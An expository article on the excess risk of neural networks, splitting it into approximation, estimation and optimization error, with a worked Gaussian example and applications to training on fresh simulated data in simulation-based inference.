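# Excess risk of neural networks: approximation, estimation and optimization error, and training on fresh simulated data

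## Risk, simulators and training by gradient steps

In statistical learning theory, the excess risk of a predictor is the amount by which its average loss on new data exceeds the lowest average loss that any predictor could reach. For neural networks, theorists usually split excess risk into three parts, as *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) does. Roughly, approximation error comes from the limits of what the networks can represent, estimation error from having finitely many examples, and optimization error from imperfect training. Most of that theory assumes a fixed dataset. Many scientists now train networks on simulated data instead, where generating another example takes only more computing time, and this changes which of the errors matter.

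### Loss and risk

A predictor is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$ and returns a guess at an unknown quantity $y$, the label. In an example from Petersen and Zech's *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2025), the input lists six features of a coffee, including its acidity, price and origin, and the label is its quality on a scale from 0/10 to 10/10. A loss function $L(f(x), y)$ measures how bad a guess is. Petersen and Zech prefer the squared loss $(f(x)-y)^2$ to a loss that is 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one. If a coffee's quality is 8/10, the squared loss is 0.16 for a guess of 4/10 and 0.01 for a guess of 7/10, while the other loss is 1 for both.

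Suppose now that some probability distribution generates the pairs $(x, y)$. The population risk of $f$ is its average loss over that whole distribution:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

With real data nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can compute this average. What one can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on $n$ examples at hand:

$$\hat R_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f(x_i), y_i).$$

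For a predictor fixed in advance, the empirical risk equals the population risk on average and converges to it as $n$ grows. This fails when $f$ is chosen using the same $n$ examples, because the choice favours predictors that happen to fit those examples. The difference between a trained network's population risk and its empirical risk is its generalization gap, and a large gap indicates overfitting.

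The Bayes risk is the lowest population risk that any function of $x$ can reach:

$$R^* = \inf_{f} R(f).$$

The unavoidable risk $R^*$ is rarely zero. Two people may taste the same coffee and rate it differently, and then no function of the six features can agree with both. The excess risk of $f$ is the rest of its risk, $R(f) - R^*$. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) defines it in the same way and adds that both the risk and the excess risk are unknown in practice.

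"Excess risk" and "Bayes risk" have other meanings in the literature. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines excess risk relative to the best predictor in the chosen class rather than the best predictor of any kind, which excludes approximation error. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser, 2024) uses "Bayes risk" for the average loss of any estimator, whereas learning theorists use it only for the minimum average loss.

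### Simulators as a source of labelled examples

Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, define a simulator as a computer program that takes a vector of parameters $\theta$, makes a series of random internal draws, and outputs data $x$. In the introductory example of *Simulation-Based Inference* (Deistler, Boelts and colleagues, 2025), $\theta$ is the angle at which someone throws a ball and $x$ is the distance it travels. The force of the throw is constant, but the program adds a random tailwind and a random measurement error, so the same angle gives a different distance each time.

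Scientists usually want to go the other way, from the data back to the parameters. The Bayesian recipe starts from a prior $p(\theta)$, a distribution that describes which parameter values are plausible before anyone has seen the data. It combines the prior with the likelihood $p(x \mid \theta)$, the probability of the data given the parameters, to get the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid x) \propto p(x \mid \theta)\, p(\theta).$$

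The likelihood is hard to evaluate because it is the sum of the probabilities of every internal path by which the program could have produced $x$. Cranmer and colleagues mention particle-physics simulations with billions of internal random variables, and no one can compute this sum for such a program, even though anyone can run it.

Running the simulator is enough to produce training data, however. Drawing $\theta$ from the prior and running the simulator at that $\theta$ gives one draw from the joint distribution $p(\theta, x) = p(\theta)\,p(x \mid \theta)$, as *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2023) states formally. *Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (Rödder, Hentschel and Engelke, 2025) explains that estimating a parameter then becomes an ordinary prediction problem, with the simulated data as the input and the parameter that generated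 it as the label. Nobody has to label the data by hand, the label is exact because the simulator started from it, and the researcher can generate as many pairs as needed.

For the ball, Deistler and colleagues drew 1,000 angles from a normal distribution restricted to the range from 0 to 90 degrees, simulated one throw for each, and trained a network on the 1,000 pairs. They then gave it distances of 13, 15 and 16 metres, and for each it immediately returned a distribution over angles, with no further simulation. This approach, in which a network is trained once and then reused on any new observation, is called amortized inference. It is worthwhile when there are many observations. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues give the example of a NASA satellite that takes about a million measurements of light spectra a day, each of which needs its own estimate of carbon dioxide.

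Several fields train networks this way. In population genetics, researchers simulate DNA samples under an assumed population history and train networks to recover features of that history. In spatial statistics, likelihoods for extreme events at many locations are often too hard to compute. Sainsbury-Dale, Zammit-Mangion and Huser (2022), in *Likelihood-Free Parameter Estimation with Neural Bayes Estimators*, trained a network on simulated fields, then used it to estimate the parameters of extreme sea temperatures in the Red Sea from hundreds of fields in a fraction of a second. In tabular prediction, researchers generate whole synthetic datasets, rows and labels included, and train one network, called a prior-data fitted network, to fill in missing labels in a table it has not seen.

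With a simulator, researchers can sample from the distribution that defines the population risk, so they can estimate $R(f)$ from new runs as precisely as computing time allows. That risk is an average over the prior and the simulator, not over real data. Deistler and colleagues warn that the effect on the results can be severe if no parameter setting makes the simulator resemble the real data.

### The best possible predictor

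Which function reaches the Bayes risk depends on the loss. Take squared loss first, with a single number $\theta$ as the label, and write $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x]$ for the posterior mean, the average of $\theta$ among all simulated pairs that share the data $x$. Split the error of any predictor in two:

$$f(x) - \theta = \big(f(x) - m(x)\big) + \big(m(x) - \theta\big).$$

Square both sides and average. The cross term vanishes, since for each fixed $x$ the first bracket is a constant and the second averages to zero. What remains is

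$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - m(x))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(m(x) - \theta)^2\big].$$

The second term does not depend on $f$, and the first is never negative and equals zero when $f = m$. So the posterior mean is the best predictor, and the Bayes risk is the average variance of the posterior. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (Berner, Grohs and colleagues, 2021) states this as a lemma for any regression task whose label has finite variance. Under squared loss, the excess risk is therefore the mean squared distance between the predictor and the posterior mean.

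Other losses give other summaries of the posterior, and Sainsbury-Dale and colleagues list the median for absolute error and the mode for the 0–1 loss. A single number can be a poor summary whichever loss is used. In the ball example, a distance of 13 metres fits a low throw and a high throw but nothing in between, and the posterior mean can fall between the two.

The remedy is to let the predictor return a whole probability density $q(\theta \mid x)$ and to charge it the log loss, $-\log q(\theta \mid x)$, which is small when the density is high at the true parameter. Add and subtract $\log p(\theta \mid x)$ inside the average:

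$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(\theta \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(\theta \mid x)}{q(\theta \mid x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}[-\log p(\theta \mid x)].$$

The first term on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the posterior to $q$, averaged over $x$. This divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and is zero only when they are the same, so the best predictor under log loss is the posterior itself. The first term is therefore the excess risk, and the second term, the average entropy of the posterior (its spread, measured on a log scale), is the Bayes risk.

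One can train towards the posterior using only simulated pairs, because the $\theta$ in each pair is a draw from the posterior for its own $x$. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (Dax, Heimel and Louppe, 2026) explains that this holds because the joint distribution is the same whether $\theta$ or $x$ is drawn first. One draw per observation is very little, but a large number of different observations makes up for it, provided that the posterior changes smoothly from one to the next. The paper also points out that the entropy term is usually unknown. A log loss of 1.3, say, can therefore be used to compare a network with another on the same problem, but not to determine how far either is from the best.

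### A running example

A problem small enough to solve by hand avoids this difficulty. A simulator draws a parameter $\theta$ from the normal distribution $N(0,1)$, then draws an observation $x$ from $N(\theta, 1)$, which is the same as adding noise of variance 1 to $\theta$. The task is to guess $\theta$ from $x$ under squared loss. One run might give $\theta = 0.8$ and noise of $-0.3$, so $x = 0.5$.

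By Bayes' rule the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood, and so to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\theta^2}{2} - \frac{(x-\theta)^2}{2}\right).$$

The exponent equals $-(\theta - x/2)^2 - x^2/4$, and the last term does not depend on $\theta$, so the posterior is normal with mean $x/2$ and variance $1/2$. The best predictor is therefore $f^*(x) = x/2$, and the Bayes risk is 0.5 because the posterior variance is the same for every $x$. Half of the prior variance of $\theta$ remains, and no network or amount of simulation can reduce the risk below this level.

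This is easy to check for predictors of the form $f(x) = ax$. Their error is $(a-1)\theta$ plus $a$ times the noise, so their population risk is $(a-1)^2 + a^2$. At $a = 1/2$ the risk is 0.5. The predictor $f(x) = x$, which returns the observation unchanged, has a risk of 1 and an excess risk of 0.5, the same as always predicting 0. A small error in the slope adds little risk. For example, $a = 0.6$ gives a risk of 0.52, an excess of 0.02.

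Under log loss, the Bayes risk of the same problem is the entropy of a normal distribution with variance $1/2$, about 1.07 nats. A predictor that returned $N(x/2, 1)$, which has the correct mean but twice the correct variance, would have an excess risk of about 0.10 nats, even though its mean has zero excess risk under squared loss.

### Networks and gradient steps

In practice the researcher does not know the formula $x/2$ and searches for a good predictor among neural networks. The simplest useful kind has one hidden layer. For a single input it computes

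$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{W} v_j\, \sigma(w_j x + c_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function, often $\sigma(t) = \max(0, t)$. Each of the $W$ terms is a neuron, and a deeper network feeds the outputs of one layer of neurons into the next. Choosing the layout, meaning the number and width of the layers and the function $\sigma$, fixes the architecture. The remaining numbers, here $3W + 1$ of them, are the weights, and the network class is the set of all functions that the architecture can produce as the weights vary. With $W = 2$ this class already contains the best predictor of the running example, because $x/2 = \tfrac12\sigma(x) - \tfrac12\sigma(-x)$. For log loss the output has to describe a distribution. A network can return the mean and variance of a normal distribution, for instance, though for the ball Deistler and colleagues used a normalizing flow, a type of network that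 can represent densities with several peaks.

The member of the class with the lowest empirical risk on a given set of examples is the empirical risk minimizer. Training tries to get near it by gradient descent: compute how the empirical risk changes with each weight, move all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeat. A single exact step requires one gradient computation for every example, and there may be millions. Stochastic gradient descent replaces the exact gradient with a rough one from a minibatch, a small random subset of the examples. If $u_k$ stands for all the weights after $k$ steps, $G_k$ for the average gradient of the loss over the minibatch and $h_k$ for the step size, the rule is

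$$u_{k+1} = u_k - h_k G_k.$$

The running example shows how rough a minibatch gradient can be. We train the predictor $ax$ from $a = 0$ with a step size of 0.1 and minibatches of one. The loss on a pair has gradient $2x(ax - \theta)$. For the pair $x = 0.5$, $\theta = 0.8$, this is $-0.8$, so the step moves $a$ to 0.08, towards the best value of 0.5. If the next pair is $x = 0.6$, $\theta = -0.4$, the gradient is about $0.54$ and $a$ falls back to roughly 0.03. The gradient of the population risk at $a = 0$ is $-2$, so neither pair gave a gradient close to the true one, and the second had the wrong sign. But the average gradient over all possible pairs equals the true one, and over many steps the errors largely cancel.

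Larger minibatches make the steps less noisy, but each step takes more computation. Petersen and Zech show that with a constant step size the weights generally do not settle, but get close to a minimum and then jitter around it. The usual remedy is to shrink the steps as training goes on. The risk of $ax$ is a parabola in $a$ with a single minimum, but the risk of a real network as a function of its weights can have several local minima. Berner and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent may end in one that is not the lowest.

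Training on a fixed set of examples usually means shuffling the set, splitting it into minibatches and taking one gradient step on each. One pass through the set, which uses every example once, is called an epoch. With the 1,000 simulated throws and minibatches of 50, an epoch takes 20 steps. That is rarely enough, so training reshuffles the set and makes another pass. After 100 epochs, each throw has been used in 100 weight updates. With a simulator, we can instead draw 50 new throws for every step and discard them afterwards.

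## How excess risk splits into three errors

A trained network usually has some excess risk, whether it was trained repeatedly on a fixed set of examples or on new simulated examples at every step. The architecture may be too small, the examples too few or the training too short, and solving one of these problems does little about the others. Learning theorists separate the causes by comparing the trained network with the empirical risk minimizer and with the best network in the class.

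### Adding and subtracting two risks

Write $\mathcal F$ for the network class and $R_{\mathcal F} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} R(f)$ for the lowest population risk in it. Let $\hat f$ be the empirical risk minimizer on the $n$ training examples and $\tilde f$ the network that training actually returns. Subtract and add $R(\hat f)$, then do the same with $R_{\mathcal F}$:

$$R(\tilde f) - R^* = \underbrace{R(\tilde f) - R(\hat f)}_{\text{optimization error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat f) - R_{\mathcal F}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_{\mathcal F} - R^*}_{\text{approximation error}}.$$

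The split is an algebraic identity, so it holds for every loss and every training method. Approximation error cannot be negative, because the Bayes risk is the lowest risk of any function, including the networks. Estimation error cannot be negative either, because $\hat f$ is in the class. Optimization error can be negative, because training lowers the empirical risk, while optimization error is a difference in population risk.

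Brown and Ali (2024), in *Bias/Variance is not the same as Approximation/Estimation*, describe approximation error as systematic because it does not depend on the particular data sample. Estimation error is random because a different sample would have a different minimizer. Optimization error depends on the sample, the starting weights and the order of the minibatches.

The running example shows the first two errors at work. Constant predictors, $f(x) = c$, have population risk $1 + c^2$, so the best of them always guesses 0, with its excess risk of 0.5. That is the approximation error of the class, and more simulations cannot reduce it. For the class of predictors $f(x) = ax$, the risk found earlier can be rewritten as

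$$(a-1)^2 + a^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\left(a - \tfrac12\right)^2,$$

so the class has no approximation error, and the excess risk of any member is $2(a-\tfrac12)^2$.

Suppose the simulator produces three pairs $(x, \theta)$: $(1, 1.1)$, $(2, 1.3)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. The slope with the lowest empirical risk is $\sum x\theta / \sum x^2 = 4.2/6 = 0.7$. Its population risk is 0.58, so the estimation error is 0.08. Its empirical risk is only 0.07, so the predictor would look far better than it is to anyone who did not know the Bayes risk.

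### From two terms to three

The older version splits excess risk into only two terms, estimation error and approximation error, because it assumes that the learner finds the empirical risk minimizer exactly. Brown and Ali trace this split to Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis's 1974 book on pattern recognition. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the usual explanation that a small class of functions underfits because its approximation error is large, and a large class overfits because its estimation error is large.

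Optimization error entered in 2007 with Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. Finding the exact minimizer is often expensive, and they argued that it is also unnecessary, since the empirical risk is itself only an approximation of the population risk. An algorithm can stop well before it converges. They described how early by a tolerance $\rho \ge 0$, such that

$$\hat R_n(\tilde f) < \hat R_n(\hat f) + \rho.$$

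The tolerance $\rho$ applies to the empirical risk, while the optimization error is a difference in population risk. The two are related only through an upper bound. Bottou and Bousquet show that the estimation and optimization errors add up to at most a constant times the sum of $\rho$ and a term that shrinks as $n$ grows.

The learner can then choose the class, the number of examples and the tolerance. Bottou and Bousquet tabulated what typically happens to each error, and to the computing time, as each of these grows:

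| | Larger class | More examples | Larger tolerance $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | falls | | |
| Estimation error | rises | falls | |
| Optimization error | no fixed direction | no fixed direction | rises |
| Computing time | rises | rises | falls |

According to *Modern Methods in Associative Memory*, a larger function class needs more computation to get equally close to its minimizer, so with a fixed amount of computation a larger network can have a larger optimization error.

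The best learning strategy depends on whether the number of examples or the computing time is the limit. Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if it is limited by the number of examples. There is then enough time to make $\rho$ as small as one likes, so optimization error becomes negligible and only the trade-off between approximation and estimation error remains. A problem is large-scale if it is limited by computing time. It can then be better to minimize less accurately, because the time saved can be used to process more examples. A problem with a million examples can therefore be small-scale if the computer is fast enough.

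A researcher with a fast simulator is always in the large-scale case, because only the time to make and process examples limits how many they can use. If one simulation takes an hour, the number of examples is again the limit. The paper won the Test of Time award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, according to Google Research's *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* (2018). By then, large datasets had made the large-scale case common.

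### Why a poor optimizer can learn fastest

Bottou and Bousquet compared four algorithms by how long each takes to reach a given excess risk. To make this tractable, they used predictors that are linear in $d$ weights and a convex loss, so that the empirical risk has a single minimum. They also compared upper bounds on the errors. Three constants describe the problem. The condition number $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the empirical risk at its minimum. When $\kappa$ is large, the minimum lies in a long, narrow valley, along which plain gradient steps make slow progress. The constant $\nu$ bounds the noise in the gradient from a single example, relative to the curvature. Estimation error falls roughly as $(d/n)^\alpha$, where the exponent $\alpha$ is between $\tfrac12$ and 1.

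Stochastic gradient descent here uses minibatches of one example. The second-order versions multiply the gradient by the inverse of the matrix of curvatures, which removes the effect of the valley. Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| Algorithm | Cost of one step | Steps to reach tolerance $\rho$ | Time to reach excess risk $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | $nd$ | $\kappa \log\frac1\rho$ | $\frac{d^2\kappa}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}} \log^2\frac1\varepsilon$ |
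| Second-order gradient descent | $d^2 + nd$ | $\log\log\frac1\rho$ | $\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}} \log\frac1\varepsilon \,\log\log\frac1\varepsilon$ |
| Stochastic gradient descent | $d$ | $\frac{\nu\kappa^2}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d\nu\kappa^2}{\varepsilon}$ |
| Second-order stochastic gradient descent | $d^2$ | $\frac{\nu}{\rho}$ | $\frac{d^2\nu}{\varepsilon}$ |

The excess risk $\varepsilon$ in the last column is in addition to a multiple of the approximation error, which does not depend on the algorithm.

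As an optimizer, stochastic gradient descent is the worst of the four or close to it. To make $\rho$ ten times smaller, it needs ten times as many steps, whereas gradient descent needs only a few more. With a million examples, 100 weights, $\kappa = 10$ and $\nu = 100$, and ignoring constants, gradient descent needs about 69 steps to reach $\rho = 0.001$. Those steps use 69 million single-example gradients, while stochastic gradient descent uses 10 million. To reach $\rho = 0.000001$, gradient descent uses 138 million and stochastic gradient descent 10 billion.

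But with 100 weights and a million examples, the bound on the estimation error at $\alpha = 1$ is about 0.001, so lowering the tolerance far below that to reach the second target barely changes the population risk. At the accuracy worth reaching, stochastic gradient descent is ahead by a factor of seven.

The last column of the table generalizes this argument. The fastest way to reach an excess risk of $\varepsilon$ is to set the tolerance to about $\varepsilon$ and use just enough examples to bring the estimation error down to $\varepsilon$, which requires $n$ to be roughly $d\,\varepsilon^{-1/\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Gradient descent processes all of these examples at every step, so its time grows with $n$, while the leading term for stochastic gradient descent does not depend on $n$. If estimation error falls slowly, with $\alpha = \tfrac12$, halving the target excess risk makes gradient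 descent take at least four times as long and stochastic gradient descent twice as long.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) restates the comparison for an unlimited supply of examples and a fixed computing time $T$, as with a fast simulator. Even if estimation error falls as $1/n$, the most favourable realistic assumption, the best achievable error is proportional to $1/T$ for stochastic gradient descent and to $\log(T)/T$ for gradient descent on a full set. If the risk curves upwards at least as steeply as some parabola in every direction, no method that uses only $k$ noisy gradients can guarantee an error better than order $1/k$. Some algorithms avoid this limit on a fixed set by storing gradients and correcting them when an example is reused, but this speeds up minimizing the empirical risk, not the population risk.

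These results are less conclusive for neural networks than the table suggests, because the risk of a neural network is not convex in the weights and neither analysis covers that case. Even in the convex case, the $1/T$ rate requires step sizes matched to the smallest curvature, which is often unknown, and *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* notes that the advantage shrinks as the condition number grows. The reasoning about budgets still applies to neural networks, so it is worth minimizing the empirical risk only until the optimization error is about the size of the estimation error.

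### The split for simulators

Chan, Spence and colleagues (2018) applied the same three-term split to simulated data in *A Likelihood-Free Inference Framework for Population Genetic Data using Exchangeable Neural Networks*, averaging each risk over the prior and the simulator. They trained a network on simulated DNA samples to locate recombination hotspots, short stretches of the genome where chromosomes exchange DNA unusually often. They drew a new minibatch from the simulator at every training step, which they called simulation-on-the-fly.

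Chan and colleagues write that simulation-on-the-fly guarantees a small estimation error and that neural networks typically have a small approximation error, so the main remaining error is optimization error. They argue that fresh data reduces this too, because the population risk is a smoother function of the weights than the empirical risk on a fixed set and has fewer poor local minima. Since the best predictor under log loss is the posterior, they conclude that the trained network gives calibrated posteriors, assuming the optimization error is small.

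Much of the argument rests on the optimization error, which the split does not bound. When a run uses each example once, the empirical risk minimizer is the network that would best fit all the examples simulated during the run. Training never computes this network, and after a short run it may still be poor. Using each example once helps keep estimation error small because it lets a run use more examples.

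### When stopping early beats the minimizer

Optimization error can be negative. In the running example, the empirical risk minimizer was $a = 0.7$, with an excess risk of 0.08. If training stops at $a = 0.6$, the excess risk is 0.02, so the optimization error is $0.02 - 0.08 = -0.06$. Stopping there fits the three training pairs less well, with an empirical risk of 0.09 instead of 0.07, but fits new pairs better on average.

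This could easily happen by accident. Gradient descent on the three pairs, starting from $a = 0$ with a step size of 0.1, reaches 0.55 after three steps and 0.61 after four on its way to 0.7. With three other pairs, the minimizer might have been 0.4, and stopping at 0.3 would then have raised the excess risk from 0.02 to 0.08.

Averaging over many training sets shows which effect is larger. If the three observations stay at 1, 2 and −1 and the parameters behind them are redrawn many times from their posterior, $N(x/2, \tfrac12)$, the minimizer is 0.5 on average, with a variance of $1/12$, and its average excess risk is $2/12$, or about 0.167. Three steps of gradient descent always cover 78.4% of the distance from 0 to the minimizer, because the speed depends only on the observations. The slope after three steps is too small, averaging 0.392 instead of 0.5, but it varies less from set to set,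 and its average excess risk is 0.126. The average optimization error is therefore −0.041.

With 3,000 pairs of the same typical size, the minimizer has an average excess risk of about 0.0002. The same three steps now leave an excess risk of 0.023, nearly all of it positive optimization error.

Rödder and colleagues use the three-term split for networks that estimate parameters from simulated data, and they call the last term "typically negative". They attribute this to regularization, meaning any technique that keeps training from fitting the examples too closely, such as penalties on large weights, dropout (switching off random neurons during training) and early stopping. In their simulations, networks estimated the one parameter of a five-dimensional model of extreme values. With 100 training examples, the networks overfitted with or without regularization. With 1,000, both did better,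 and the regularized network's risk quickly approached the Bayes risk. Their theorems omit the last term and cover an empirical risk minimizer with limited weights. They regard this as conservative because the omitted term is typically negative.

Chan and colleagues treat optimization error as the main cost that remains, and Rödder and colleagues treat it as a benefit. They are describing different amounts of data. The trained network belongs to the class, so its population risk is at least $R_{\mathcal F}$, and therefore

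$$R(\tilde f) - R(\hat f) \;\ge\; -\big(R(\hat f) - R_{\mathcal F}\big).$$

Optimization error can be negative, but it can at most cancel the estimation error. The estimation error is large with 100 simulated examples and almost zero with millions of fresh ones, so with millions, any remaining optimization error is practically all positive.

Early stopping does not always help, even on a fixed training set. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) gives a condition for linear least squares under which the average excess risk eventually rises with more training, and a converse condition under which every further step lowers it. Which condition holds depends partly on the step size schedule.

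Some theorists, including Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, avoid negative values by defining optimization error on the empirical risk, as $\hat R_n(\tilde f) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal F} \hat R_n(f)$. For the stop at $a = 0.6$, this version is $0.09 - 0.07 = 0.02$, while the population version is −0.06. This definition turns the exact split into an upper bound. The average excess risk is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest difference between population and empirical risk over the class, plus this optimization error, with the last two averaged over training sets. Much of the theory that Jiao and colleagues review assumes the optimization error is zero, and so describes a minimizer that training may never reach.

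Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, also measure optimization error on the empirical risk. On average, the trained network's excess risk over the best member of the class is at most this error plus the network's generalization gap. They bound the gap using stability, which is how much replacing one of the $n$ training examples can change the loss on any point. For convex, smooth losses, they prove that the worst-case instability and worst-case optimization error of any iterative algorithm, at any step, add up to at least a constant divided by $\sqrt n$. An algorithm that lowers the empirical risk very fast must therefore be more sensitive to individual examples. Accelerated gradient descent converges faster than plain gradient descent but is less stable.

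### When many networks fit perfectly

The split uses the empirical risk minimizer, which Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity is unique. This is true for the slope in the running example, but usually not for a network with more weights than examples. *Fit without fear* (2021) explains that the networks with the lowest empirical risk then generally form continuous families. The population risks of these networks can differ.

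Mücke and Steinwart (2019), in *Global Minima of DNNs*, construct two networks that both minimize the empirical risk but have very different population risks. They cut the input space into small cubes and predict the average label within each cube, a standard method that works well when there are enough examples. Then they add a very narrow spike at each training input, just high enough to hit that example's label. The spikes cover almost no volume, so they hardly change the population risk, but they reduce the empirical risk to its lowest possible value. For the second predictor, they reverse the sign of every cube's average and again add spikes that hit the labels. Networks with two hidden layers of at least $4dn$ and $2n$ neurons can represent both predictors, for input dimension $d$ and $n$ examples. As $n$ grows, the risk of the good network converges to the Bayes risk, and the bad network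 converges to the negative of the best predictor. In the running example that would be $f(x) = -x/2$, with an excess risk of 2, four times that of always guessing 0.

If training returned the bad network, its optimization error would be about 2 with the good network as the reference. With the bad network as the reference, the optimization error would be zero and the estimation error about 2. The choice of reference changes the two errors but not their sum, $R(\tilde f) - R_{\mathcal F}$. Rödder and colleagues suggest picking one of the minimizers arbitrarily. This keeps the algebra valid, but then a very large network with "no optimization error" on a small fixed set may still predict badly.

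### How the split differs from bias and variance

Textbooks often use another decomposition for the same purpose. For squared loss, average the predictions of a training method over all possible training sets. Bias is the mean squared distance between this average predictor and the best predictor, and variance is the mean squared distance between an individual trained predictor and the average one. The average excess risk is their sum. (Some authors call this bias the squared bias.)

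Brown and Ali worked out exactly how bias and variance relate to the three errors. Bias is the approximation error plus a part of the estimation error that they call estimation bias. Estimation bias is the risk of the average predictor minus the lowest risk in the class. Variance is the average optimization error plus the rest of the average estimation error. *Statistical Learning Theory* matches bias with approximation error and variance with estimation error, while *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) calls these pairs qualitatively similar but not the same.

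The slopes trained on three pairs show the difference. These are averages over redrawn parameters, as before, with rounded values:

| | Trained to the minimum | Stopped after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation error | 0 | 0 |
| Estimation error | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Optimization error | 0 | −0.041 |
| Excess risk | 0.167 | 0.126 |
| Bias | 0 | 0.023 |
| Variance | 0.167 | 0.102 |

For the minimizer, the two decompositions agree, as Brown and Ali show they must for linear least squares when the class contains the best predictor. After the early stop, the bias is 0.023 because training systematically stops short of the best predictor. The approximation error is still zero because the class contains that predictor. Mistaking the bias for approximation error would lead someone to try a larger network, which could not help here.

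The bias can also be smaller than the approximation error. Brown and Ali give the example of regression stumps, which predict a constant value on each side of a single threshold. The average of two stumps with different thresholds has three levels, so it is not a stump, and it can fit better than any stump. The estimation bias is then negative and offsets some or all of the approximation error. In their experiments with decision trees on synthetic data, the bias fell to zero beyond a depth of six, though even the best possible tree still had some approximation error. The same can happen with neural networks, because the average of two networks of a given width is generally not a network of that width.

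The split into approximation, estimation and optimization error also applies to more losses than the bias–variance decomposition does, because it requires only that the risks exist. The usual form of the bias–variance decomposition holds for a family of losses that includes squared loss and, with a different kind of average, log loss, but it doesn't hold for 0–1 loss.

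## How approximation and estimation error depend on network size and number of simulations

Chan and colleagues argue that mainly optimization error remains, based on the claim that neural networks typically have a small approximation error. Whether this error is small depends on the size of the network, the kind of distribution it can output and how it condenses the data. Enlarging the network to reduce the approximation error can raise the estimation error, because there are more weights to estimate.

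### How many neurons a good approximation takes

The claim usually rests on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, independently, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. For any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance, some network with one hidden layer stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region. The early proofs assumed that $\sigma$ is sigmoidal, meaning that it rises from one limit to another like a smoothed step. Hornik later extended the theorem to a much wider class of $\sigma$, according to *From Universal Approximation Theorem to Tropical Geometry of Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2025).

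Rödder and colleagues worked out when the theorem applies to networks that estimate parameters from simulations. The posterior mean must be continuous in the data, which holds if the parameter range is closed and bounded and the density of the data varies continuously with both the data and the parameter. The data must also fall in some bounded region with high probability, whatever the parameter. Datasets outside that region add little to the error, because a second hidden layer can clip the network's output to the parameter range, which limits the squared error. Under these conditions, a large enough network makes the approximation error arbitrarily small. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since in the running example the parameter is unbounded, yet two neurons represent the best predictor exactly.

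The theorem does not tell anyone how large the network must be. Rödder and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, the number of neurons in a single hidden layer grows at least exponentially with the number of inputs. The statistician Andrew Barron found a large class of functions that need far fewer. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, writes the function $f$ as a combination of waves with frequencies $\omega$ and amplitudes $\hat f(\omega)$, and measures how strongly it oscillates by

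$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\,d\omega.$$

If $C_f$ is finite and the inputs lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, then for every $W$ there is a network with $W$ sigmoidal neurons whose mean squared distance from $f$ is at most

$$\frac{(2rC_f)^2}{W}.$$

When $f$ is the posterior mean, this bounds the approximation error under squared loss. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives the rate as $1/\sqrt W$ because it measures distance rather than squared distance.

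We can prove this by writing $f$, apart from a constant, as an average over infinitely many neurons, each with an output no larger than $2rC_f$. If we draw $W$ of these neurons at random and average them, the result equals $f$ on average, and its variance is at most $(2rC_f)^2/W$. At least one draw must have a squared error no larger than the average, so a network with squared error within this variance bound exists.

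For the wave $\cos(kx)$ on the interval from −1 to 1, $C_f$ is $k$ and the bound is $4k^2/W$. Guaranteeing a mean squared error of 0.01 with this bound requires 400 neurons for $k=1$ and 40,000 for $k=10$. The bound is much too pessimistic for a single input, where Barron notes that the best bound for step functions is $(rC_f/W)^2$, which requires only 100 neurons for $k=10$. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) also improves on the $1/\sqrt W$ rate when there are few inputs, but the improvement disappears as the number of inputs grows.

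The bound improves most on older methods when there are many inputs. Older methods, such as polynomials and splines, add up building blocks chosen in advance and adjust only how much of each to use. Barron proved that with $D$ inputs, no choice of $W$ fixed building blocks can bring the squared error below order $W^{-2/D}$ for every function with the same limit on $C_f$. With 10 inputs, making the error 100 times smaller takes 100 times as many neurons but 10 billion times as many fixed building blocks.

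The constant $C_f$ can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and a network then needs exponentially many neurons. Barron lists many functions for which $C_f$ grows only in proportion to $D$ or $\sqrt D$, but a researcher who does not know the posterior mean cannot look up its constant. The theorem also shows only that a good network exists. Barron wrote in 1993 that it was unknown whether any algorithm could provably find one in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

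### Limits that a wider network does not remove

A network trained with log loss can only output distributions from the family its designer chose, such as the normal distributions. The normal distribution with the lowest average log loss has the same mean and variance as the posterior, so a network that outputs normal distributions can at best match that mean and variance, however wide it is.

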